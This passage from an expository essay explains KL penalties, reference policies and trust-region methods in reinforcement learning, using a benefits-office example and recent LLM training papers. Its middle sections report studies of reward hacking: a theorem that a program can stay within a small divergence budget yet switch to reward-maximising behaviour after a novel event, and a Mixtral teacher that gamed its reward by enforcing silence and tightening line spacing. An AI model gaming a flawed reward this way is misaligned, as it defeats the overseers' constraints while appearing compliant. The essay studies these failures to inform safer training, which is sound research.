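π(*a*) ∝ π_ref(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β),

where π_ref is the reference policy, *r*(*a*) is the reward for action *a*, and the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a check is worth £12 more than paying without one, and the penalty is also £12 per nat. The best policy then multiplies the odds of a check by *e*, about 2.72. From a reference of 20%, it checks 40% of claims, and further learning leaves it there. If the managers reset the reference to 40% and start again, the best policy becomes 65%. Further resets bring it to 83% and then 93%.

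So the fixed reference stops the office at 40% even if 83% would be better. The managers could weaken the penalty, but in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which training stalls with or without a KL penalty towards the starting model. They measure a model's "coverage" by the average number of attempts it needs to produce one of the best answers, and their starting model needs at most six. Under a basic policy gradient, the average reward rises throughout, but the best answer becomes exponentially rare for a time. Learning almost stops because the method gets very little signal from an answer the model almost never gives.

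Something similar could happen in the office. Suppose staff occasionally telephone a claimant instead of opening a full check, and that calling works best. Full checks are more common and also do some good, so early learning strongly favours them. The calls almost stop, while the office's average results improve.

A fixed penalty does not prevent coverage from collapsing, because the penalty has to be weak if the final policy is to come close to the best possible reward, and a weak penalty pulls significantly only after coverage has collapsed. Huang and colleagues instead use a strong penalty and frequently reset the reference to the latest policy. If the program solves each round exactly, its shortfall from the best possible reward after *t* rounds is at most β ln(*C*)/*t*, where *C* is the starting model's coverage. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 1 and *C* = 6, the shortfall is at most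 0.18 after ten rounds. They also prove versions for approximate solutions, in which, on most questions, the policy keeps at least half its original chance of giving a best answer.

In these theorems, a policy is good if its reward is high, so they do not address the danger of a faulty reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is more relevant because its experiments use a learned predictor of human preferences. It compares resets with a fixed reference whose penalty weakens each round, on a schedule that gives both methods the same ideal policy. In the office example, a fixed reference of 20% with a penalty of £4 per nat leads to 83%, as do three rounds with resets at £12. The weakening penalty did better than a constant one but worse than the resets. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the program near a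 region where the predictor has already proved accurate. This is evidence that a fixed reference is not always safer when the reward is imperfect.

### What recent training recipes use

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) states that training on human preferences almost always measures change from the initial fine-tuned model. Recipes for training models to reason vary more. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek's training procedures and ProRL among those that reset the reference periodically. ProRL's developers reported that a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference could come to dominate training and slow it down. Kimi K1.5 and K2 also measure from a recent policy, through a formula that compares the new probabilities with the old ones rather than through a separate penalty. A*-PO and SPO keep the reference fixed. Two other recipes from 2025, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero,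 omit the KL penalty.

One likely reason for the difference is that a program can check the answers to many reasoning problems, for instance by comparing them with known solutions. Developers who trust the reward more have less reason to worry about the model moving far from a fixed reference. A benefits office can't check its decisions this way, so it has more reason to keep the fixed reference that newer training recipes have often dropped.

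*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a moving reference in a method that rewards a model for shorter reasoning. If the policy changes too fast, the model learns to stop early and loses the ability to reason. A penalty for moving away from a periodically updated reference policy prevents a single large jump, but it would not prevent a long series of small moves towards answers that are too short.

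One compromise is to measure change from a running average of past policies. *Sample-efficient Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Data for Dialogue Management* (Su, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) does this for a telephone system that recommends restaurants. Suppose the office's average gives nine-tenths of the weight to its own previous value and one-tenth to the latest checking rate. With the same limit of 0.01 nats, the office would need about 80 steps to reach 80%, rather than ten. The policy still drifts, but more slowly, so people have more time to object.

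### When the reference is an imitation

The value of a fixed reference depends on the policy it represents. With language models, the reference is the starting model, which has learned to imitate human writing and represents people imperfectly. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a program can stay close to such an imitation without staying close to the people being imitated.

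Suppose the office wants a program to stay close to the practice of its trusted staff, and builds an imitation of them from old case files. Three divergences are involved:

- D(staff‖imitation), which training the imitation makes small.
- D(new policy‖imitation), which the KL penalty or limit keeps small.
- D(new policy‖staff), which the managers actually care about.

With an ordinary distance, if a new policy is close to an imitation of trusted staff, and the imitation is close to the staff, then the new policy must also be fairly close to the staff. KL divergence doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the staff never suspend a payment without reading the claim, but the imitation does so once in a thousand claims, because a limited set of files can't rule it out. D(staff‖imitation) is then only 0.001 nats. A new policy that does so five times in a thousand claims is about 0.004 nats from the imitation,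 well inside a limit of 0.01. Its divergence from the staff is infinite, because it does something they never do.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows why better imitation may not solve this. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that might describe the staff's behaviour. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so the imitator favours simple explanations. It then shifts weight towards programs that predict the records well. Nobody could run such an imitator, but it represents extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

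For any program that has predicted the staff well so far, there is a slightly longer one that makes identical predictions until some new event occurs, such as the payroll system's first failure, and then predicts that the staff will do whatever earns the highest reward. Both programs fit the records from before the event equally well, so the longer one keeps its share of the weight in the imitator's beliefs. If it needs 20 extra bits, programs of this kind hold at least 2⁻²⁰ of the total weight, or about one part in a million. A new policy that switches to pursuing the highest reward after the event is therefore at most ln(2²⁰), or about 14 nats, from the imitation.

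The 20 bits are only an illustration. In the theorem, the number of bits depends on the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the reward, the event, and a figure that combines the target score with the probability the imitator gave to past events, plus a small constant. The total doesn't grow with how long the program runs, and it is enough to change the program's behaviour permanently, however the trusted staff would have acted.

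The quantity of records does not appear in the bound either. More records help only because more simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this help arrives extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this with the difficulty of finding something simple that happened to you for the first time last month, compared with your second month of life. Developers of self-driving cars have enormous records and still meet new road conditions all the time.

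Rewards often carry over to new situations more easily than habits do. A program that can work out how to earn reward in a new situation will therefore only sometimes be able to work out what the staff would normally do there. When the payroll system fails, for example, "pay the right people" still has a clear meaning, but nobody has yet shown what a careful official does without the system.

The theorem also requires a capable program and a reward that becomes harmful when maximised, because otherwise the switch would do no damage. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought that a penalty measured from the true trusted policy would work but agreed that nobody can implement one.

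Cohen and colleagues also examined total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. It did much worse than KL divergence, and they do not conclude that KL divergence is a bad measure. Under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself rather than an imitation. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and suspending payments unread scores best. The program could then do so 5% of the time, although the staff never do. A finite limit on the new policy's KL divergence from the staff's policy would forbid this, because any action with zero probability under the reference must keep zero probability.

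### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model released in 2023. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and a program trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The program earned more reward when a separate model rated the student's replies as more positive in tone. Its reference policy was also Mixtral, which can imitate a teacher reasonably well.

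The usual penalty per token (a word fragment) proved hard to set. A low penalty stopped restraining the program once it had found a rewarding strategy, and a high one kept it from learning anything. So the experimenters instead built in a hard limit, a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because the program had learned too little.

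With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence reliably earned reward. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns to establish this pattern. After that, silence was the obvious continuation even for the original Mixtral, so maintaining it used little more of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used nearly all its budget trying to force silence and had only moderate success.

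The experimenters then used another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to compare pairs of conversations. It chose the original Mixtral's teacher over the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It also chose the 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat one in 82.3% of comparisons, so the teacher was judged worse when it had more freedom to depart from the reference.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the reference would produce about once in 22,000 conversations (*e*¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student's "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the program was within 10 nats of the reference but further than that from the people the reference imitated.

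The evidence is limited because there were few runs, the judge was a weak model by present standards, and silence was an embarrassing result rather than a catastrophic one. Silence was also simple for reasons unrelated to its high score, so the experiment did not test the theorem's conclusion that the highest-scoring policies are themselves simple to describe. It does support the idea that a program can depart from the reference policy once to enter a simple pattern and then follow that pattern with almost no further measured change.

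This affects how a limit should be stated, because the average divergence per token can fall without behaviour improving. When the experimenters lengthened the conversations and kept the total budget the same, the average fell, yet silence was about as frequent as before under the 10-nat budget and more frequent under the 20-nat one. In the office, a limit of 0.01 nats per claim seems tight, but it allows 20 nats over 2,000 claims, and a program could use most of them on the few days when something unusual happens.

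### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that signals when it is uncertain what the trusted people would do. It keeps a set of the most credible explanations of the records and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows, instead of averaging over all the explanations that fit. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person instead of acting.

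Suppose three credible models of the staff put the chance that a claim is checked at 15%, 20% and 25%. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it checks 15% of claims, pays 75% unchecked and refers the remaining 10% to a supervisor. If any of the three models gives suspending a payment unread zero probability, the imitator does too. It refers claims much more often when the models disagree widely, as they might on the day the payroll system fails.

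If the set contains the true description of the staff, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the staff would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the staff, so keeping it within 10 nats of the imitator also keeps it within 10 nats of the staff. By including enough explanations, a designer can make it as likely as desired that the true one stays in the set, provided that the imitator considered it initially. Cohen and other colleagues proved in earlier work that requests for help become rare in the long run.

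Cohen and colleagues reported no experiment testing this remedy. The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, and they did not know how to approximate it well. Several separately trained models might replace the set of explanations, but the researchers were reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there was strong reason to think the models covered every important possibility. The method also needs people available to answer, and it limits how far a program can improve on them. If no trusted member of staff has ever thought of telephoning claimants, the program will not introduce the practice, however well it would work.

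The office has one advantage over a language-model developer: the staff whose judgement it trusts still work there, so it can ask them what they would do in a case that no file covers. The case files are a poor substitute for these staff, who also know things that the files leave out.

### Detecting drift

The simplest precaution is to save a copy of the original policy and keep measuring the distance from it, whichever policy sets the limit for each step. This makes drift much easier to see. An auditor who compares each quarter's decisions with the previous quarter's needs about 300 claims to gather 3 nats of evidence, or odds of 20 to 1, that the policy has changed. By the time the office checks 80% of claims, an auditor who compares its decisions with the original policy needs only four claims for the same amount of evidence.

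In machine learning, developers can record the KL divergence from the original model at every step. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook on training language models, describes the typical warning signs: the reward rises steadily, the divergence climbs without levelling off, and the model does worse on a test not used in training. In Verma's experience, this pattern usually appears between steps 100 and 300, although those runs used only one or a few processors and the range may not apply elsewhere. Verma recommends strengthening the penalty on divergence or stopping sooner. Refreshing the reference about every 100 steps suits only methods designed for a moving reference, because it weakens the tie to the original model.

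Refreshing the reference also resets the measured divergence to zero, however far the model has moved from the original. A developer who uses a moving reference therefore needs a second record that measures change from the original, as does an office that replaces its baseline every year.

Distance alone doesn't show whether a change is bad. A rise from 20% to 80% might be the right response to a wave of fraud, while a policy 0.004 nats away may include something the staff would never do. This is why the separate test matters. The office could have experienced staff assess a random sample of old and new decisions without knowing which policy produced them. They should also look for kinds of decision that never occurred under the original policy, since an average over thousands of ordinary claims can hide a few unusual ones.

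The office can also use both references. It could limit each quarterly step to 0.01 nats from the last policy and require managers to justify the whole change before the total exceeds 0.10 nats from the original. The office would then stop at 39%, because the fourth step, to 46%, would exceed the total limit. The managers would have to compare 46% directly with 20%, using evidence on waiting times and wrong payments from the whole period. If they still prefer the higher rate, they can openly adopt a new baseline and keep the old one on file.

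## Measuring and limiting the size of a step

The limit of 0.01 nats in the office's rules came from experiments with simulated robots, and there is no reason specific to benefit claims for choosing that number. Researchers have tried to derive a limit from theory instead. Their work explains why a large step is risky even when every estimate behind it is accurate. It also shows that a limit strict enough to guarantee improvement would let the office change almost nothing.

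### Why accurate estimates go out of date

A policy affects which situations arise, as well as what happens in them. The paper *Safe Policy Iteration* gives the usual reason for small updates. Similar policies lead to similar situations, so estimates made under one are a good guide to the other.

A toy version of the benefits office shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the office handles one claim at a time and is either clear or busy. A check leaves it busy when the next claim arrives, and an unchecked payment leaves it clear. Paying without a check always scores 0.5. A check scores 1 when the office is clear, because staff catch errors quickly, and 0 when it is busy, because honest claimants wait. The office starts clear, must use one checking rate *p* throughout, and discounts each later claim by a factor of 0.9. Its return then works out as

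5 + 5*p* − 9*p*².

At the present rate of 20% the return is 5.64, out of a possible maximum of 10. The best rate is about 28%.

The managers do not know this formula. They have records made at 20%, when the office was busy for 18% of the (discounted) time. Suppose they can learn from those records exactly what a check is worth in each condition. If they assume that the office will still be busy 18% of the time, they get the estimates in the second column.

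| New checking rate | Estimated gain | True gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.28 | −0.08 | 0.36 |

Checking more claims makes the office busy more often, and checks do harm when the office is busy. When the step doubles, the estimated gain doubles but its error quadruples. The estimate is therefore nearly right for a small enough step, but for a large one the error exceeds the estimated gain. More records from the same policy would not reduce this error, because the managers' figures for each condition are already exact.

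### An exact formula for the difference between two policies

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, stated the relationship exactly. They start from the advantage of an action, which is how much better or worse it is to take that action once and then return to the old policy than to follow the old policy all along. If V(*s*) is the expected return from situation *s* under the old policy, the advantage of action *a* is

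A(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *r* + γV(*s*′) − V(*s*),

where *r* is the reward and *s*′ the situation that follows.

Now let the new policy run, and add up the advantages of everything it does, discounting as usual. The first decision contributes *r*₀ + γV(*s*₁) − V(*s*₀). The second contributes γ*r*₁ + γ²V(*s*₂) − γV(*s*₁). The two terms in V(*s*₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step, until only the rewards and −V(*s*₀) remain. The rewards add up to the new policy's return, and V(*s*₀) is on average the old policy's return. So

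J(new) − J(old) = expected value of A(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γA(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²A(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …,

where J is the return and the expectation is over situations and actions *under the new policy*. Researchers call this the performance difference identity.

For the move from 20% to 30%, the average advantage of the new policy is 0.032 per claim when the office is clear and −0.068 when it is busy. At 30% the office is clear 73% of the time. The discounted number of claims is 10, so the identity gives a true gain of 7.3 × 0.032 − 2.7 × 0.068 = 0.05. The managers' estimate uses the old proportions, 82% clear and 18% busy, and gives 8.2 × 0.032 − 1.8 × 0.068 = 0.14. Nobody can observe the new proportions before the new policy is in force, so every practical method uses the old ones, with some safeguard meant to limit the resulting error.

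### Mixing in a little of the new policy

The method Kakade and Langford proposed is called conservative policy iteration. It finds a candidate policy that looks best by the old estimates, then adopts it only part of the time:

new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × candidate.

In the toy office, the estimates favour checking, so the candidate rule is to check every claim. With α = 1/8, the office applies the candidate rule to one claim in eight and its old rule to the rest, which raises its checking rate from 20% to 30%.

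They proved that the true gain is at least

α*G* − 2α*m*[1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

*G* is the estimated gain from adopting the candidate completely, and *m* is the largest magnitude of the candidate's average advantage in any situation. The first term grows in proportion to α, while the second grows roughly in proportion to α² when α is small, as the errors in the table do. So if *G* is positive, some positive α guarantees an improvement.

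For the office, *G* is 1.12 and *m* is 0.544. A move to 30% has a guaranteed gain of 0.14 − 0.72 = −0.58, so the theorem guarantees only that the office will lose no more than 0.58. The largest move with a guaranteed improvement is to about 21%, though any rate between 20% and 35% would actually be better than 20%. The guarantee is this conservative because it has to hold for every problem with the same *G*, *m* and γ. Kakade and Langford say that there is a two-situation problem in which the loss is as large as the formula allows.

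Their full algorithm repeats the step until no candidate offers a worthwhile estimated gain. With high probability, every update improves the policy and the algorithm stops within 72*R*²/*e*² rounds, where *R* is the largest reward and *e* is the shortfall they tolerate in finding the best candidate. With *R* = 1 and *e* = 0.1, the limit is 7,200 rounds. A computer can run that many in a simulator, but an office that changed its policy every quarter would need up to 1,800 years.

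Kakade and Langford also assume that the learner can restart from a chosen range of situations any number of times. They acknowledge that this is a much stronger assumption than having only "irreversible" experience, in which the learner has a single history and cannot go back. For a reformer, this assumption matters more than the arithmetic. Restarts give the learner experience of situations that its current policy rarely reaches. Without them, a poor policy can look like the best available, because the situations where it could be improved hardly appear in the learner's records. In their example of 50 positions in a row with the goal at one end, a learner acting at random would need about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal once.

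### The trust-region bound

Mixing two whole policies is awkward when each is a neural network, so Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any new policy that chooses its actions with some randomness.

Suppose two copies of the office receive the same claims and draw the same random number between 0 and 1 for each claim. The old office checks the claim if the number is below 0.2 and the new one if it is below 0.3, so they make the same decision nine times in ten. Their queues are identical until they first disagree, so estimates made in the old office are valid in the new one until then. The old estimates also account correctly for the first disagreement. Errors come only from later disagreements, when the new office is already in a situation that the old one would not have been in.

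Let α now be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any situation, which for the office is 0.1, and let ε be the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any situation. The chance that the offices have disagreed before decision *t* is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. After ten claims it is already 65%. The error in the estimate for that decision is therefore at most 4εα[1 − (1 − α)ᵗ]. Adding these errors over all decisions, with discounting, gives at most

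4εγα² / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))],

which is in turn no more than 4εγα²/(1 − γ)². Finally, the square of the total variation distance is never more than the KL divergence. The result is

true return ≥ estimated return − C × (largest KL divergence in any situation), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

A program that always chose the policy with the highest right-hand side could never lower its return, because keeping the old policy makes the penalty zero and leaves the return unchanged.

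Suppose the office's managers do not know ε and cautiously assume it is 1. With γ = 0.9, C is 360. The divergence of the old policy from the new is 0.0257 nats, so the penalty for moving from 20% to 30% is about 9.3. The return is therefore guaranteed to be at least 5.64 + 0.14 − 9.3, or about −3.5. The managers learn nothing from this guarantee, because no policy in this office can score below zero.

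The penalty is too large partly because of a series of simplifications. It is 1.9 under the formula with both factors in the denominator, 3.6 after the next simplification, and 9.3 after KL divergence replaces total variation. The actual error is 0.09, so even the smallest of these penalties is about 20 times too large.

If the managers would accept a penalty of 0.1, they could move by about one percentage point. The bound would still not guarantee an improvement, because the estimated gain from one extra point is only 0.014. For a guarantee, they would have to stay below 20.12%, or about one extra check in every 800 claims. No claimant or auditor would notice the change, and the office could not measure whether it had worked.

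### Replacing the guarantee with a setting that works

Schulman and colleagues knew that C led to "prohibitively small steps". In their experiments γ was 0.99, which makes C equal to 39,600 if ε is 1. A step of 0.01 nats would then carry a penalty of 396, while the discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 100. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the method they ran, replaces the penalty with a limit of 0.01 nats on each step.

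The program differs from the theorem in two other ways. It estimates advantages from samples instead of assuming they are known exactly, and it limits only the average divergence, not the divergence in every situation. The second change would matter a great deal in a public office. Suppose the office raised its checking rate from 20% to 80% for one claimant in a hundred, perhaps those in a single town, and kept the rate the same for everyone else. The divergence for that group would be 0.83 nats, but the average over all claimants would be 0.0083, which is within the limit.

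The experiments support using the fixed limit in practice. A comparison method with a fixed penalty did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward. The theorem's stricter limit, which applies to every situation, could be tested on a simple pole-balancing task. The version using it learned somewhat more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same. The program also checked each proposed step and shortened it until the estimated return improved and the limit held. Without this check, it occasionally took a large step that ruined its performance. The evidence comes from simulated robots and video games, where a ruined run wastes some computer time.

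*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes that TRPO is too computationally demanding for very large models because it needs information about the curvature of the divergence. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a simpler method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each action in its records, the program divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. While this ratio stays within a band such as 0.8 to 1.2, the program learns as usual. Once the ratio leaves the band in the direction that the reward favours, the program gets no further credit for moving it that way. The 2017 paper describes this as removing the incentive to go outside the band. It does not prevent the ratio from doing so, since learning from other actions can still push it further.

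The office example shows how loosely the band controls a step. If checks have done better than payments, the program stops learning from its recorded checks when the checking rate reaches 24% (1.2 times 20%). But it keeps learning from its recorded payments until their share falls to 64% (0.8 times 80%), at which point the office is checking 36% of claims.

Some guarantees survive in a weaker form. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, bounded the loss from a step in terms of the average divergence, which programs like TRPO do control. The worst possible loss is

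√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the limit in nats and ε is now the size of the new policy's average advantage in whichever situation makes it largest. If the toy office moves to 26%, a step of about 0.01 nats, it can lose at most about 0.5 of its 5.64. That is a real protection against disaster, although it comes with no promise of improvement, and the managers could calculate it only because the example supplies ε.

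Achiam and colleagues' method also lets a designer limit specific harms separately from the reward. The benefits office might cap the average number of weeks that honest claimants wait. Each update must then meet the cap according to current estimates, and the bound on how far it could exceed the cap has the same form as the bound on how much reward it could lose. They tested the method on simulated robots with safety limits. Of the methods here, it comes closest to limiting a policy's effects on people rather than how often staff take each action. But someone has to name the harm in advance, and a few families could still wait for months while the average stays under the cap.

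The original guarantee, that no step makes things worse, has been hard to recover for large systems. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that no version of conservative policy iteration yet keeps this guarantee at each step when a program has to approximate the value of situations, as it must for any large problem.

### Choosing what to measure

Any limit needs a measure of change, and measures that give similar results for ordinary adjustments can give very different results for rare practices. Chi-squared divergence is a common alternative to KL divergence and total variation. It is the sum, over all actions, of the squared change in each action's probability divided by its old probability. A small change in the probability of an action that was rare under the old policy therefore adds a lot to the total.

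Suppose the office sets a limit on each measure just high enough to allow the move from 20% to 30%. It then considers a practice that staff now use for one claim in a thousand, such as telephoning the claimant.

| What the office limits | The practice may rise from 0.1% to | May the office drop it entirely? | May the office start something it has never done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 10.1% | Yes | Yes, for up to 10% of claims |
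| KL divergence of old from new | 3.0% | No | Yes, for up to 2.5% |
| KL divergence of new from old | 1.6% | Yes | No |
| Chi-squared divergence of new from old | 0.9% | Yes | No |

TRPO limits the divergence of the old policy from the new. The ban on dropping a practice resembles Leopold's advice to keep all the parts, although it does not preserve the skills or equipment behind the practice. The last two measures suit an office that trusts its staff, but they prevent the office from trying a good new idea.

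Russo (2026) showed in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that chi-squared limits are, in general, stricter about rare actions than limits on the KL divergence of the new policy from the old. As an action's old probability p gets smaller, the highest new probability a chi-squared limit allows falls in proportion to √p. Under the KL limit, it falls far more slowly, in proportion to 1/ln(1/p).

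Russo's main result is about a program that collects records, keeps those that ended well, and imitates the actions taken in them. Although this method looks nothing like a trust region, Russo proved that it takes exactly the best step under a particular chi-squared limit, whose size depends on how much the choice of action affected success. Suppose an office checks 20% of its claims, chosen at random, and that checked claims end well 60% of the time and unchecked ones 50%. Among the claims that ended well, 23% were checked, so the office raises its checking rate from 20% to 23%, and its overall success rate rises from 52% to 52.3%.

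A manager who says "do more of what worked" follows much the same rule. In its exact form, the rule never makes performance worse, but it can leave performance almost unchanged. In Russo's example of two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round closes only 1% of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better one. The proof that performance never gets worse assumes that the program imitates the successes perfectly, which is impossible with a finite set of records, and that what counts as success is what people want.

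### A tiny change in action with a large effect

All these measures compare what two policies do in a given situation, not the situations that result. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) demonstrated the difference in *Correlated Proxies* with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a program decides how much insulin to give. Its reward placed too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the program learned to give slightly less at each moment. By any measure of actions, it stayed close to the standard treatment, but the shortfalls accumulated and the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

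The benefits office could make a similar mistake with its backlog. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims a month and staff can check at most 2,800 of them, the 28% limit mentioned earlier. If a policy sends 27.5% of claims for checking, staff keep up. If it sends 28.5%, they leave 50 cases unfinished every month, and after three years 1,800 families are waiting. The divergence between the two policies is only about 0.00025 nats. An auditor who saw only the decisions would need about 12,000 claims to be fairly sure that anything had changed, but anyone who looked at the waiting list would know within a few months.

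Laidlaw and colleagues proposed limiting the change in a policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each situation taking each action. The office never has 1,800 families waiting under the old policy, so a new policy that leads to a queue of that size is very far from the old one by this measure.

The researchers compared KL penalties on a program's actions with KL penalties on its occupancy measure in several simulated tasks. In the insulin task, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, the standard treatment scored about −72,600 and the program with no limit scored −599,000. With a penalty on its actions, the program scored −73,400, much better than with no limit but no better than the standard treatment. With a penalty on its occupancy measure, it scored −48,900. In a simulated pandemic, too, only the occupancy penalties produced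 a clear improvement.

Replacing KL with chi-squared mattered much less. In the insulin task, it changed the occupancy score only from −48,900 to −47,600. In a traffic simulation, a chi-squared penalty on situations alone did worse than either penalty on actions. The scores are for the best penalty strength tried, which was selected using the true objective, and a designer would not have that objective in practice.

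They also proved that when the program optimises an imperfect measure of performance, almost no limit on actions alone can guarantee how much true performance improves. This is consistent with the TRPO bound, which assumes that the reward is correct.

A limit on situations suits a public office better in principle but is much harder to apply. Laidlaw and colleagues could run each new policy in a simulator and train a second program to tell its situations from the old ones. The office would have to forecast its waiting list or try the new rate somewhere and observe the results. Managers can easily forecast a backlog by comparing arrivals with capacity. Effects such as families borrowing money while they wait are much harder to forecast, and the office's description of a situation may not include them.

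### Revisions for language models

Developers of language models have run into similar problems with PPO. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of many thousands, most of them very unlikely. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this makes PPO's ratio a poor measure of change. The total variation distance between two policies is half the average size of (ratio − 1) over all the tokens the old policy might have chosen, but PPO uses only the ratio for the token that was chosen.

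With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, PPO cuts off learning when a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. It allows another token to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, which moves 19%. The same distortion would arise in the benefits office, where recorded telephone calls could earn credit only until their share rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while unchecked payments could fall from 80% to 64%.

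Qi and colleagues replace the ratio with a direct estimate of the divergence. To reduce computation, they estimate it either from two categories, the chosen token and all other tokens combined, or from only the most likely tokens. In their tests on competition mathematics, training was more stable and reached higher scores. Other proposals keep PPO's general form. *BandPO* (2026) calculates a different band for each action according to its probability, and *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) limits the variance of the ratio, which equals the chi-squared divergence when taken over the old policy's choices.

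They also derived a version of the TRPO bound for responses of fixed length, but it is no more usable than the original. For a response of *T* tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty is 2*T*(*T* − 1) times the square of the largest total variation distance. The penalty for a 1,000-token response stays below 0.1 only if no token's probabilities shift by more than about 0.02 percentage points.

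The position of a change matters too, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so an early departure can affect everything after it. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that a departure's weight in the error bound is proportional to the number of tokens still to come. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a departure at the first token has 999 times the weight of one at the second to last. They set tighter limits near the beginning, and tighten them further when earlier tokens have already used up much of an overall allowance. This method had the best average scores in their comparisons on three years of a mathematics competition. However, the weights describe the worst case, and an early token may make no difference to the answer.

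*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the change in everything written so far instead of one token at a time. This matters because small changes multiply. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely (a ratio of 1.01), the whole passage becomes 2.7 times as likely. In tests where the program learned from records made by a noticeably older policy, the method beat one that uses a single ratio for the whole response by 6.5 percentage points. Li, Wu and colleagues describe the choice between token and whole-response limits as unsettled even among 2026 models. DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 use token limits, and Ling-2.6 uses whole-response limits.

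All three groups report gains on the same base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The results are good evidence that PPO's ratio was chosen for convenience rather than as a carefully considered measure of change. They are weaker evidence about which measure to use where success is harder to judge.

The finding about early departures has a counterpart in public administration. A claim passes through several decisions, and the first may be whether to class the claimant as employed or self-employed. Because that choice determines which forms the claimant receives, which staff handle the case and which evidence counts, a slight change in how staff make it deserves more scrutiny than an equally slight change to the final letter.

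### What reformers mean by small

Reformers judge the size of a step mainly by its consequences, which may bear little relation to the distance between the old and new policies. Suppose the office replaces its standard letter with a clearer one and never sends the old one again. The KL divergence is infinite in both directions, and nobody is worse off. Suppose instead that the office starts suspending payments on one claim in 10,000 without reading the claim. The divergence of the old policy from the new is only 0.0001 nats. If the office handles 200,000 claims a year, 20 families lose their income.

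The first result also depends on how someone lists the actions. If the list has a single entry for "send a letter", the change of wording has a size of zero. Robots have a fixed set of joints to move, but an office can describe its work in many ways, and each description gives a different size for the same reform.

For a related reason, this measure does not capture reversibility. The distance from 20% to 30% is almost the same as the distance back, so undoing a reform counts as about as big a step as making it. Scott's concern was whether a reform could be undone, and returning to the old rate may not repair the harm. Kakade and Langford assume restarts, so this problem does not arise in their mathematics.

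Lindblom and Popper also cared about whether people could understand a change. Raising the rate from 20% to 30% for everyone is one change, and officials can discuss it and look for its effects. A reform that instead added 15 exceptions for different groups and kept the average near 21% would be much smaller in nats but much harder to follow. Rawat contrasts a "control culture", which usually takes the objective and the workings of the world as given and looks for a policy that does well, with an "inference culture", which tries to find out how the world works. Trust regions come from the control culture, whereas Popper wanted reforms that would also help people learn how the world works.

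The office could still use a limit in nats, but that limit would not replace other safeguards. The office could separately cap waiting times, require a manager's approval for any decision that cannot be undone, and change one rule at a time. The formal work also suggests a test that managers can use without a theorem. Before moving to 25%, they write down the gain they expect, which is 0.07 in the toy office. If they later measure 0.05, the old estimates have begun to fail, and the next step should be smaller or wait for new records. With real claims, a difference that size could easily be chance, so the managers might need many months of data to tell.

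## Judging a change from records of the present policy

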